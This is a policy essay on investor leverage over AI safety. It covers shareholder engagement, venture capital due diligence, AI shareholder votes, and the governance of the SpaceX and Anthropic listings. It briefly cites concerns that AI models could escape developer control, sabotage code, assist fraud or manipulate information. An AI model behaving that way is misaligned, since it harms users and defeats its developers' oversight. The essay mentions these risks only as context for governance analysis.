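The best-known success of engagement is the 2021 proxy fight at ExxonMobil. Engine No. 1, a new investment fund, owned a tiny share of Exxon but won three seats on its board. It argued that the company needed a credible plan for the move away from fossil fuels (Hunter, 2026, *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*). BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street backed some of the fund's candidates. The campaign also criticized Exxon's poor returns, and the company had lost $22 billion the year before, so even shareholders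 who didn't care about the climate had a reason to vote for change.

Exxon remained an oil company after the new directors took a quarter of the board seats. In 2022 it adopted a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, which excludes the much larger emissions from customers burning its fuel. In 2024 it finished buying Pioneer, a shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. It also sued two investors who had proposed faster emissions cuts, and continued the case after they withdrew the proposal.

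Exxon has since sued California over two laws that make large companies disclose their emissions and climate risks. An Exxon-backed coalition called Carbon Measures launched the same week, according to *Time Lauds Head of ExxonMobil Anti-Climate Initiative as a “Climate Leader”* (Zuckerman, 2026). Zuckerman works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the coalition. Public Citizen says the coalition's accounting method would shift responsibility for emissions from oil companies and carmakers to consumers.

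If the aim was to make Exxon produce less oil, the campaign failed. Shareholders elected three new directors, but the board still had a duty to seek profits for them, and oil was profitable again within a year. Nobody can know what Exxon would have done with its old board, and the new directors may have improved its spending decisions.

The investors who supported the ExxonMobil campaign later came under investigation. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published a rare "report of investigation" into large asset managers and state pension funds. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a wider effort to curb climate activism by investors. The SEC brought no charges against BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street, but the report puts at risk their right to file the short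 disclosure form reserved for passive owners, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). Working with other investors, which helped engagement succeed in *Active Ownership*, is now legally riskier.

### Climate Action 100+

Climate Action 100+ is the largest attempt at joint engagement. Investors launched it in December 2017 to press the highest-emitting companies to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, improve board oversight and disclose more. They planned to run it for five years and later extended it to 2030. The initiative's *Progress Update 2025* (2026) counts more than 600 members.

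Members' successes have mostly been disclosures. In 2023 investors asked Enel, an Italian electricity company, to publish its strategy for giving up coal, a timetable for each plant and the obstacles it faced. Enel published a plan for its five remaining coal plants and repeated its existing goal of leaving coal by 2027. Investors also asked the consumer goods company Unilever to check whether its trade associations lobbied against climate policy. Unilever's first review, in March 2024, found 13 of 27 associations fully in line with its position. A year later 18 were fully in line, and several associations had moved away from obstructive lobbying positions, which is a better result than a report alone.

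Every year Climate Action 100+ has outside analysts score the companies it targets. The 2025 scores, which Climate Action 100+ (2025) published for 164 companies, show which kinds of progress were common:

| What the company did | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Disclosed that its board oversees climate risk | 91% |
| Set a medium-term emissions target | 85% |
| Set a long-term emissions target | 80% |
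| Cut its emissions over three years | 69% |
| Set a short-term emissions target | 41% |
| Cut emissions intensity in line with a 1.5°C path for its industry | 32% |
| Published a credible plan for meeting its own targets | 8% |
| Met the full criteria for lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement | 2% |

Companies readily promised to cut emissions by 2050, when most current executives will have retired. Far fewer set near-term targets, and most gave few details of how they would pay for the cuts. The 69% that cut their emissions are more encouraging, but the figures include no comparison with similar companies that investors left alone. Cheaper renewable power, new regulations and sales of dirty plants could explain some of the fall. Climate Action 100+ itself says that companies seem to move fastest where strong regulation backs up the investors.

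The membership of the investor group Climate Action 100+ has become less powerful, especially in the United States. Between June 2023 and autumn 2024, 71 investors left, according to IPE, a pensions news outlet. Of these, 45 withdrew voluntarily, most of them American, and the others left for administrative reasons such as mergers. ISS-Corporate's *Climate Action 100+* lists J.P. Morgan Asset Management, State Street and the bond manager PIMCO among those that withdrew, while BlackRock moved its membership to an affiliate outside the US. Goldman Sachs Asset Management left too. Many left under pressure from American politicians who called the group an illegal cartel, but the departures also followed a change in June 2023, when the group started asking members to push for action as well as disclosure.

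The remaining investors can't bargain as a bloc, because the group's rules require members to decide independently how to vote and whether to sell, and forbid them to share confidential plans with each other. A company that refuses a request can therefore guess that most of the several hundred investors won't react. The group is still running and published a revised scorecard in April 2026. But in its 2025 results, US and Canadian companies scored lower because they now mention climate change less in their disclosures.

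### Cheap requests and expensive ones

In these cases, companies mostly agreed to things that cost them little or that they could defend as good business. Enel was already closing its coal plants. Exxon's shareholders voted for directors who promised better returns, and Exxon then bought more oil fields. No study here directly measures how the cost of a request affects whether companies agree to it. But Karakaş and colleagues found that a company's ability to make the change mattered more for environmental and social requests. They suggest this is because such improvements are costly.

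An AI developer could grant many safety requests cheaply. It could publish test results it already has, make a board committee responsible for safety, or report serious incidents to shareholders. These steps would give investors better information, which they need before they can press for anything else. Delaying a model until testing is finished is much more expensive. If a new model would add $3 billion a year to a developer's profit, a two-month delay would cost $500 million, and more if customers switched to a rival.

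Engagement is also slow compared with AI development. The successful requests in *Active Ownership* took a median of one year, and frontier developers now release several models in that time. An investor who objects to the testing of one model would probably not get an answer until the developer had replaced it. It makes more sense to ask for a lasting rule, such as a fixed minimum period of outside testing before any release. But managers have the strongest reason to refuse that kind of rule, because it would slow down every future model.

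## Do venture capital firms check the safety of the AI companies they fund?

In theory, venture capital funds are better placed to enforce a safety standard than almost any other investor. They investigate an AI company before they invest, and they invest when it may not survive without their money. Most stock market investors buy in years later, when the company is already large and its founders have secured their voting rights.

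### How a funding round works

Suppose a start-up with eight employees is building a chatbot to advise patients about their medicines and wants to raise $5 million. An interested fund meets the founders and reads their business plan. If it is still interested, it offers a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of the price and the rights it wants. Once the founders sign, lawyers begin the detailed checks and draft the contracts at the same time, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer's *Venture Financing Process* (2024).

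Law professors Aran and Packin (2025) describe in *Due Diligence Dilemma* how those checks work. The lead investor sends the company a list of requests. The company puts the requested documents in an online folder, and the investor asks about anything that looks odd or incomplete.

The fund can insist on safety at several points. Before it signs, it can ask how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and who tested it, and decline to invest if the answers are poor. In the contract, it can demand a warranty, a statement that the company guarantees to be true. If the company warrants that doctors tested the chatbot and they didn't, the fund can claim damages. The fund can also take a board seat, require regular reports, and negotiate protective provisions, which forbid the company to do certain things without its investors' consent. It can also pay in stages, such as $2 million now and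 $3 million after the chatbot passes an agreed test.

Board seats, reports and protective provisions are ordinary, and an MIT guide to term sheets covers all three. But investors mostly use them to protect their money, for example by vetoing a sale of the company at a low price.

Investors can also have a veto over a company's use of a particular technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*, the standard American template contracts for venture deals added a rule in 2020 that a company needs the consent of its preferred shareholders (usually the VC funds) to issue cryptocurrency. The company doesn't need that consent if the board, including the investors' directors, has approved. Lawyers could draft a similar rule for releasing an AI model that nobody outside the company has tested.

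### Safety terms in contracts

Funds rarely publish the contracts they sign, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a contract requires an AI company to run safety tests. The contract templates that lawyers start from are easier to examine. In the United States, these come from the National Venture Capital Association, and Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls them the industry benchmark.

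A British model contract now includes company warranties about AI and its uses, according to Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments*. These come fairly close to a safety term, but they probably serve mainly to protect the investor from legal trouble, such as a lawsuit over training data. They also describe the company as it is when it signs, so they would not oblige it to test models it develops later.

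Paying in stages would give a fund more lasting leverage, because the company would have a reason to do the tests before the next payment. The American model contracts included new language for staged payment in October 2025. Staged payment is most common in the life sciences, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Modeling the Market*, probably because a drug trial gives both sides a clear result to wait for. A safety milestone is harder to write. Mondaq's *Milestone Money* warns founders against milestones that are vague or left to investors' discretion, and "the model must be safe" is both. A workable safety milestone would name the tests, the outside tester and the passing score.

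A badly written milestone could also hurt the fund. Foley & Lardner explain that an optional clause in the American contract converts an investor's preferred shares into ordinary ones if the investor misses a payment. The investor then loses protections such as the right to be paid first if the company is sold. A fund that withheld money over a safety worry the contract didn't mention might therefore lose some of its rights.

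### What funds check, and what they disclose

Venture capital firms traditionally look at the team, the technology and the size of the market. Aran and Packin cite a survey of nearly 900 VC investors, who on average spent 118 hours on each investment, took 83 days to close it and called ten references. In early rounds, investors check who owns the shares and patents and whether the founders have a reason to stay. In later rounds, they also check accounts, customer contracts and possible lawsuits. In checks like these, a safety problem matters mainly if it could reduce the company's sales or lead to a lawsuit.

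Some AI-specific checks test whether the product is genuine. UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, suggests asking for server logs to confirm that software does the work a start-up claims to have automated. It also warns that companies may train a model on benchmark tasks without improving its real ability. Investors could usefully check whether safety test results have the same problem. A few funds go further, including Radical Ventures, which invests only in AI. It published a framework covering social and ethical impact, legal compliance and technical risk, and said it was based on the materials it uses in its own investigations.

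In 2021, Amnesty International looked at 53 of the largest VC firms and accelerators (programmes that fund and train very young start-ups) and found no evidence that 44 of them checked for human rights risks. Its 2023 report *Silicon Shadows*, produced with the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, examined the ten largest VC firms that had invested in generative AI, plus two accelerators. The researchers gave each a total score out of 16, based on its public commitments, its policy, its investigations before investing and the help it gave companies afterwards.

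Nine of the twelve firms scored zero, including Sequoia Capital, an investor in Anthropic. The accelerator Techstars scored 12, Insight Partners 8 and General Catalyst 6. Only Techstars said it checked for human rights risks before investing. Amnesty wrote to all twelve in May 2023 and again that November, and none replied.

The scores measure what firms published, so a fund that checked carefully in private would still have scored zero. A fund could also score points without checking much. General Catalyst earned one of two points for considering responsible technology when it invests, although Amnesty noted that the firm had disclosed nothing about whether it did so. The questions concerned human rights, so even a high score would have been little evidence that a fund asked, for example, whether a company's AI could help someone design a pathogen. The results are also three years old.

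### Why a fund might skip the checks

Aran and Packin argue that funds have good commercial reasons to check less than outsiders expect. According to figures they cite, about 6% of VC investments bring in 60% or more of the returns. Missing one of those companies hurts a fund much more than backing a failure.

Suppose a $10 million stake has a 5% chance of growing to $1 billion and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $50 million, or $40 million more than it costs. If extra checks would delay the deal and create a 10% chance that the founders choose another investor, the delay costs the fund $4 million on average. If the checks would find a fatal problem in one company out of ten, they save a tenth of the $10 million stake on average, or $1 million, so the fund does better by skipping them.

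Founders also prefer investors who are quick and easy to deal with, and funds compete for that reputation. When money is plentiful, a fund that asks awkward questions may lose the deal and hear about fewer deals later. So funds tend to rely on each other's checks. Bill Gurley, a partner at the VC firm Benchmark, warned in 2016 about investors who rely on famous names among a company's existing shareholders instead of investigating it themselves. Aran and Packin call this "proxy due diligence". If every fund does it, the famous investor may be the only one that checked the company, or nobody may have checked it.

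Aran and Packin's main case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that raised over $2 billion from investors and collapsed in November 2022. It had no proper bookkeeping and was closely tied to Alameda Research, a trading firm with the same founder. Sequoia invested $214 million after what it called a rigorous investigation. Tiger Global invested $38 million after hiring the consultants Bain & Company to check FTX. The market was extremely competitive in 2021, and Aran and Packin think time pressure probably led Sequoia's team to rely on reputation and other investors.

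The harm can spread beyond the investors, because employees and customers often assume that a well-known fund has examined a company thoroughly. For example, a hospital choosing a medicines chatbot might assume it had been tested because a famous fund invested in its maker, when the fund had examined only the company's accounts and patents.

A venture capital fund has even less reason to check for safety problems than for fraud, because uncovering fraud saves the fund's own money, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

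### The Responsible Innovation Labs commitments

If every fund asked the same safety questions, no fund would lose a deal by asking them. Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of investors and technology executives, tried something like this. Its co-founders included Hemant Taneja, who ran General Catalyst, and it consulted the US Commerce Department. In November 2023, 35 VC firms signed its commitments for AI start-ups and their investors, and the signatories later grew to more than 100 funds and others in the technology industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*.

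The commitments asked start-ups to set up internal oversight of AI, be transparent about how they build it, forecast its risks and benefits, test it for safety and keep improving it. The firms themselves agreed only to "make reasonable efforts" to encourage the companies they fund to adopt the commitments, to consult the commitments when investigating AI start-ups, and to foster responsible practices. A fund could therefore consult the commitments, invest in a company that met none of them, and still keep its promise.

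The coalition's early outline, Responsible Innovation Labs' *Responsible AI Coalition*, described the planned protocol as an "accountability mechanism". But the final commitments were non-binding and self-enforced, according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023). The coalition's director hoped that founders and funds would hold each other to their word. Under this arrangement, outsiders can't tell how many start-ups faced harder questions because of the commitments, or whether any fund turned a company down.

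The organisers may never have wanted strict enforcement. Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023) described the plan as aimed more at building good habits early than at forcing companies to act. It also reported that the plan was partly meant to prevent government regulation, which some investors feared would reduce their returns.

Even this mild promise drew ridicule on X, where people joked that the signatories were a list of investors to avoid, according to *Responsible Innovation Lab* in the newsletter Ben's Bites. The jokes suggest why a fund might hesitate to be the first to demand real tests, though they don't show that any signatory lost a deal.

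### Surveys and tools since 2025

In late 2025, three organisations that promote responsible investment released a set of questions for funds to use when investigating AI start-ups. The organisations were Reframe Venture (formerly VentureESG), a network of VC funds and their investors; ImpactVC, a network of funds with social aims; and the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data. The questions vary with the start-up's industry and stage. They cover how the company's choice of data and suppliers affects users' trust, legal compliance and its control over its own product, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025).

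The tool is meant to help investors decide which questions matter. Reframe Venture (2025) stressed in *Almost-Year-End-Wrap-Up* that it isn't a form to send to founders. This makes it flexible, but a fund can use it without requiring anything of a company.

The three organisations also surveyed 56 VC investors between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good. Just 27% thought their firm had enough expertise. Fewer than half included responsible AI in their investigations, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026).

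The true figures for the industry are probably lower, because the organisers sent the survey to their own networks, whose members had already shown an interest in responsible investing. They had hoped for 100 responses, and the people who answered probably cared more about the subject than those who didn't.

The survey also found that 91% saw a significant opportunity in companies that sell tools for AI safety, oversight and trust. A fund can invest in a company that sells safety tests without asking its other companies to buy any. Still, these investments could help enforcement indirectly, because a fund or customer that wants an outside test needs someone to carry it out.

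### Small start-ups and frontier developers

A seed investor, one of the first to put money into a company, has much more influence than a later one. Suppose a fund supplies $4 million of the medicines start-up's $5 million seed round and takes one of three board seats. If it pulls out, the founders may have to start fundraising again with little cash left. An investor that puts $300 million into a frontier developer's $30 billion round supplies 1% of the money, and another may replace it the same day.

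Investors' contractual rights also weaken. A protective provision usually requires the consent of a majority of the preferred shares, so a fund with 1% of them can't block a decision alone. These rights also usually end when a company lists, because the preferred shares become ordinary ones. Large investors can still influence a frontier developer, as they did when they pressed for Sam Altman's return after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, but in that case they weren't asking for more caution.

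Small companies often can't afford the safety checks a careful investor might ask for. An outside test costing $200,000 would take 4% of the medicines start-up's new funding. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to Responsible Innovation Labs, pointed out that early-stage companies lack the trust and safety teams that big companies have, according to Fortune's *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage responsible AI use* (2023). A frontier developer could easily afford the test, but no single fund can force the developer to pay for it.

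The worst dangers are mostly at frontier developers. A small start-up usually builds on another company's model, so a seed fund can help prevent errors in the start-up's product, such as wrong drug doses, but has little say over whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. The main exception is a start-up that plans to train frontier models itself. Its first investors could require testing in their investment terms before anyone knows how valuable the company will be. However, later investors may renegotiate that requirement in every round, and the founders often have many offers from the start, so they may be able to refuse it.

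Aran and Packin's dilemma probably holds for the most sought-after AI companies. In 2025 analysts expected AI companies to receive more than half of all VC money, according to ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*, and founders with several offers can choose the investor who asks the least of them. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks and test results, so a fund can learn a lot about them without delaying a deal. But unless it sends in its own testers, it learns only what is already public. The dilemma would ease if money became scarcer. Aran and Packin note that investors generally check more carefully when the market cools.

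### Pressure from the funds' own investors

LPs, who supply VC funds' money, could make safety checks a condition of their support. Amnesty recommended that they invest only in VC firms with a human rights policy and proper checks. Some large LPs already require reports on AI, according to Reframe Venture. About half of the VC investors in the 2026 survey expected questions about responsible AI the next time they raised money. American LPs appear to be asking directly about AI risk, without using the politically awkward ESG label. European funds report strong pressure too, but the pressure has not noticeably increased in recent years.

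A limited partner (LP) has little power once it has committed its money. Under the Delaware law that governs most of these funds, the partnership agreement can remove almost all of the manager's legal duties except to act in good faith. Typical agreements excuse honest mistakes, and funds rarely promise to carry out particular checks, so an LP would struggle to win a lawsuit over a careless investigation of a company. LPs also avoid suing because they want a place in the best managers' next funds. They have the most influence when a manager is raising a new fund, and Reframe Venture said in late 2025 that a weak fundraising market allowed LPs to ask for more.

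Many LPs, however, don't know what to ask. *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that in a study of large institutions, 75% considered the harmful side effects of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk, but only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop an approach. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* reports that LPs tend to rely on fund managers' knowledge while admitting that they can't evaluate those managers well. If a manager in turn relies on another fund's reputation, an LP may believe somebody has checked a company when nobody has.

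The SEC may examine funds less often, which the investment adviser Cambridge Associates expects would make it more important for investors to assess a fund's internal controls themselves (*2025 PI Operational DDQ Analysis*, 2026). These investors could ask a manager for the safety questions it put to its last ten AI companies, the answers, and any deal it turned down because of them. A manager who is short of money would probably have to reply. But the manager would still have to put those questions to founders, who may have offers from funds that don't ask.

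## What have shareholders obtained from AI companies on the stock market?

Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of most frontier developers. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and Meta trains its own models. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI, the main exception, filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, but chief executive Sam Altman said in September that the company had delayed its plans, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

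Shareholders have voted on AI at the older companies and been defeated. They also tried to influence the two new companies before they listed, but both sold their shares with the founders still in control.

### What the proposals asked for

Most AI shareholder proposals go to a vote at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Average support for these proposals was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote. The number of AI proposals at the three companies reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

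The fall doesn't necessarily mean that investors care less about AI. Support for environmental and social proposals has dropped since 2021, and one unpopular proposal can pull down the average when there are few. In 2026, a shareholder asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers, and 0.001% of votes backed the proposal. If there were ten AI proposals that year, the other nine averaged 8.4%, still lower than in 2025.

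The most popular AI proposal of 2026 asked Amazon to report on how AI and data centres would affect its existing targets for cutting emissions. It won 18.4% of the vote, down from 20.1% the year before. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked Alphabet and Meta to assess the risks of using other people's data improperly to train AI, and won 12.3% at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, almost the same as in 2025. Since 2024, other proposals at the three companies have covered deepfakes, discrimination by generative AI and the effect of AI advertising on human rights.

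None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes concerned the most severe risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a weapon or escapes its developer's control. The closest was a request that Alphabet make its audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, which won 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis thinks investors may have worried that audit committees already have too much to do. It also thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

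If that is right, requests for information should get more support than requests to reorganise the board, and among the AI proposals they did. An investor worried about severe risks could, for example, ask Alphabet to report every year on whether it followed its own safety framework. The proposal would probably still lose, but other investors could support it without taking a decision away from the directors.

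### How founders outvote everybody else

Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give founders ten votes per share and ordinary shareholders one. In such a company, a founder with 134 of 1,000 shares would own 13% of the company but cast 1,340 of the 2,206 votes, or 61%.

Mark Zuckerberg controls 60.8% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders control 52.9% at Alphabet. In both cases the founders own less than a fifth of the company by value. If every Meta shareholder except Zuckerberg backed a proposal, it would get 39.2% of the votes and fail.

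The published results therefore understate support among outside shareholders. Dividing a proposal's result by the share of votes that the founders don't control gives an estimate of that support. Meta's data proposal won 10.2% of all votes, and outside shareholders hold 39.2%, so it won about 26% of their votes. The table gives this estimate for the 2026 results that Glass Lewis reports, assuming that the founders voted against every proposal and that all other shareholders voted.

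| Proposal | Company | Share of all votes | Share of outside votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| Give every share one vote | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Assess the risks of improper AI training data | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Assess the risks of improper AI training data | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | 18% |
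| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on AI, data centres and climate targets | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

Amazon gives every share one vote, so its result needs no correction for unequal voting rights. Investors in Amazon and Meta supported the climate proposal about equally, although it appeared more than twice as popular at Amazon. The data proposal had the most support among outside owners.

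Some outside shareholders don't vote, so support among those who did was probably higher than the table shows. If outsiders at Meta cast only 80% of their votes, the 26.5% for equal voting rights would be 78% of the outside votes cast. Either way, a clear majority of outside shareholders at both companies supported equal voting rights, and the founders used their extra votes to block them.

Even so, AI proposals would fail if the founders' votes were excluded. Support from a quarter of outside owners might lead managers to make concessions in private, but it is far from a majority. None of the AI proposals in the table would have passed if every share had one vote.

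Dual-class shares can also keep a proposal off future ballots. Under thresholds that the SEC set in 2020, a company may drop a proposal that has gone to two votes in five years if the second result was below 15%. The founders' votes count towards the result. The data proposal has had two votes at each company and got less than 15% both times, so if the thresholds still apply in 2027, Alphabet and Meta could refuse to hold a third. At a company with one vote per share, the same 26% support from outside owners would have kept the proposal eligible for another vote.

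### Getting a proposal onto the ballot

Companies can also leave out proposals for other reasons, for example if a proposal interferes with ordinary business decisions. To do this, a company used to ask the SEC's staff for a "no-action" letter agreeing not to object. The staff often refused, and the company then usually held the vote.

In November 2025 the staff announced that they would not review these requests for the 2026 season, which left each company to judge its own case. An investor who disagrees with a company's decision can still sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than writing a proposal.

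Investors feared that companies would exclude many more proposals. According to Glass Lewis, the three technology companies didn't try to. Amazon gave notice that it meant to exclude seven, down from twelve in 2025. Alphabet gave notice for one in each year, and Meta for none, down from two. The change still mattered at Amazon because nobody stopped the company from excluding proposals. In 2025 the staff agreed with only five of its twelve requests, investors withdrew three of the other proposals, and four went to a vote. In 2026 none of the seven went to a vote, though about two would have at the 2025 rate.

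It is unclear whether any of those seven concerned AI. But an AI developer can now more easily avoid a vote on an awkward safety request. That matters because even a losing vote shows investors how many others share their concern.

### The letter to SpaceX

Investors should have more influence just before a company lists, because it still wants their money. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, and investment banks called underwriters find the buyers. The company also sets its voting rules at this stage, and outsiders can rarely change them later.

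Three of the largest American public pension investors tried to use that moment with SpaceX. In May 2026, New York City's comptroller (its elected chief financial officer), Mark Levine, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, and the head of California's public employee pension fund, Marcie Frost, wrote to the company together. They manage more than $1 trillion combined, according to the NYC Comptroller (2026).

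SpaceX had not yet published its plans, so they relied on press reports. They objected to permanent extra votes for Musk, to a rule that would in effect let him veto his own dismissal, and to his being chief executive, chief technology officer and chair at once. They also objected to a requirement that shareholders take disputes to private arbitration instead of court. The investors asked for:

- one vote per share, or a date on which the extra votes would expire
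- a mostly independent board, with a chair who isn't the chief executive
- no compulsory arbitration
- an independent committee to review deals between SpaceX and Musk's other companies

They also asked for a meeting. Levine told Bloomberg (2026) in June that SpaceX never answered the letter. The listing went ahead that month with Musk in control.

The four demands were for powers that shareholders would need before they could press for safety or anything else, and none concerned AI safety itself. Meeting them would have required Musk to give up control rather than money. A founder is unlikely to do that unless he can't sell the shares otherwise.

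The pension funds weren't willing to threaten the company with exclusion. Levine said New York had only ever excluded whole industries, so blacklisting a single company "would be unprecedented for us and it is not simple." He planned to buy shares and press for better governance as a shareholder. He had little to bargain with, because he had told the company in advance that it would probably get the money anyway.

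### The request to pause Anthropic's offering

In mid-October 2026 Levine sent another letter, this time about safety, asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to delay the company's IPO, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026).

Levine argued largely from what Amodei and Anthropic had already said. Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down the development of the most advanced models, and Levine replied that the same caution should apply to the timing of a share sale (东方财富网, *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制*, 2026). Boursorama's *Risques de l'IA* (2026) reports that he cited Amodei's concern that some models could become uncontrollable. He also cited Anthropic's own findings that models acting on their own might sabotage code, help with fraud or manipulate information (方, *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險*, 2026).

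Levine also argued that if Anthropic caused a catastrophe after listing, its share price could collapse and the pension funds would lose money, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). A pension official almost has to make this argument, because his legal duty is to the retirees. But the fall in share price would reflect only a small part of the damage, and a fund can limit its own loss much more easily by buying fewer shares than by pressing Anthropic on safety.

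By 方's account, the city's pension funds held about $7 million of Anthropic out of $330 billion in assets. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Anthropic's IPO could value the company at $2 trillion. At that price the city owned less than one part in 250,000 of the company, so selling its stake would have made no difference to Anthropic.

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic responded. It contacted Levine within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). At about the same time, it announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get the kind of access employees have. Levine can't take much credit for that, because Amodei had already proposed outside auditors for all the leading developers in September.

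Anthropic didn't pause. It published its prospectus on 26 October, and a week later Levine repeated his warning and added that the offering weakened shareholders' rights, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026).

The SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, instead urged Morgan Stanley, one of the underwriters, to postpone the sale. Underwriters have some reason to listen, because buyers in the United States can sue them if the prospectus is misleading. But underwriters earn their fees only if the sale happens. On 10 November the group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

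Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. NPR reports that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, on top of the $26 billion that suppliers and other private buyers had agreed to invest.

Even if all three investors who wrote to SpaceX had planned to buy shares and then refused, the underwriters would almost certainly have found other buyers, though they might have had to lower the price a little. If New York City had planned to put 1% of its pension money into the offering and then refused, it would have withheld $3.3 billion, or 4% of the shares on sale. If all three investors had done the same, they would have withheld about $10 billion, or 12%.

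Anthropic could also have waited to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. A company with that much cash doesn't need to accept conditions from new shareholders. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, so Anthropic will probably have to raise more money. Investors who want a safety condition may have a better chance then, particularly if the market has cooled.

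### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of ordinary shares and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out what holders of each class can do.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
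| A | The public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

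Anthropic's founders can sell any number of their own shares without losing their voting majority, because the Class F share always carries 50.1% of the votes. A founder who relies on shares with ten votes each, as Zuckerberg does, loses the majority once he owns less than about 9% of the company. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay.

However, NPR reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the founders in effect control the other three. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. They are meant to ensure that the company balances profit against its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

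The Trust could therefore be a much stronger check than any shareholder vote. Four directors can delay a model, dismiss the chief executive or order more testing. Mowshowitz doubts the Trust will do this, because he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the Trust if all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders who can vote agree. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests. Mowshowitz also concludes that the two groups can overrule the Trust together.

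A single founder who sides with the trustees can block this. But the trustees might give way without a formal vote if they believed all seven founders were against them. Employees have a lot to lose from a delay. NPR puts the combined holdings of 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost the average employee over $2 million.

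### What an outside shareholder can force

Outside shareholders cannot elect any directors at Anthropic or pass a proposal that the founders oppose. The founders' voting majority also makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors.

Shareholders can still sue if a company misled them, but after an accident, Anthropic's shareholders would struggle to argue that they had not been warned. The company said in its prospectus that its safeguards might not prove adequate and that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

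Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce that duty if they own at least $2 million of its shares. New York City's $7 million would be enough if the pension funds owned the shares directly. But directors meet the duty as long as their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a sensible person could have made it. *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) cites experts who say the structure also gives the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. So a shareholder might win a case against directors who never discussed a model's dangers, but probably not against directors who discussed them and released the model anyway.

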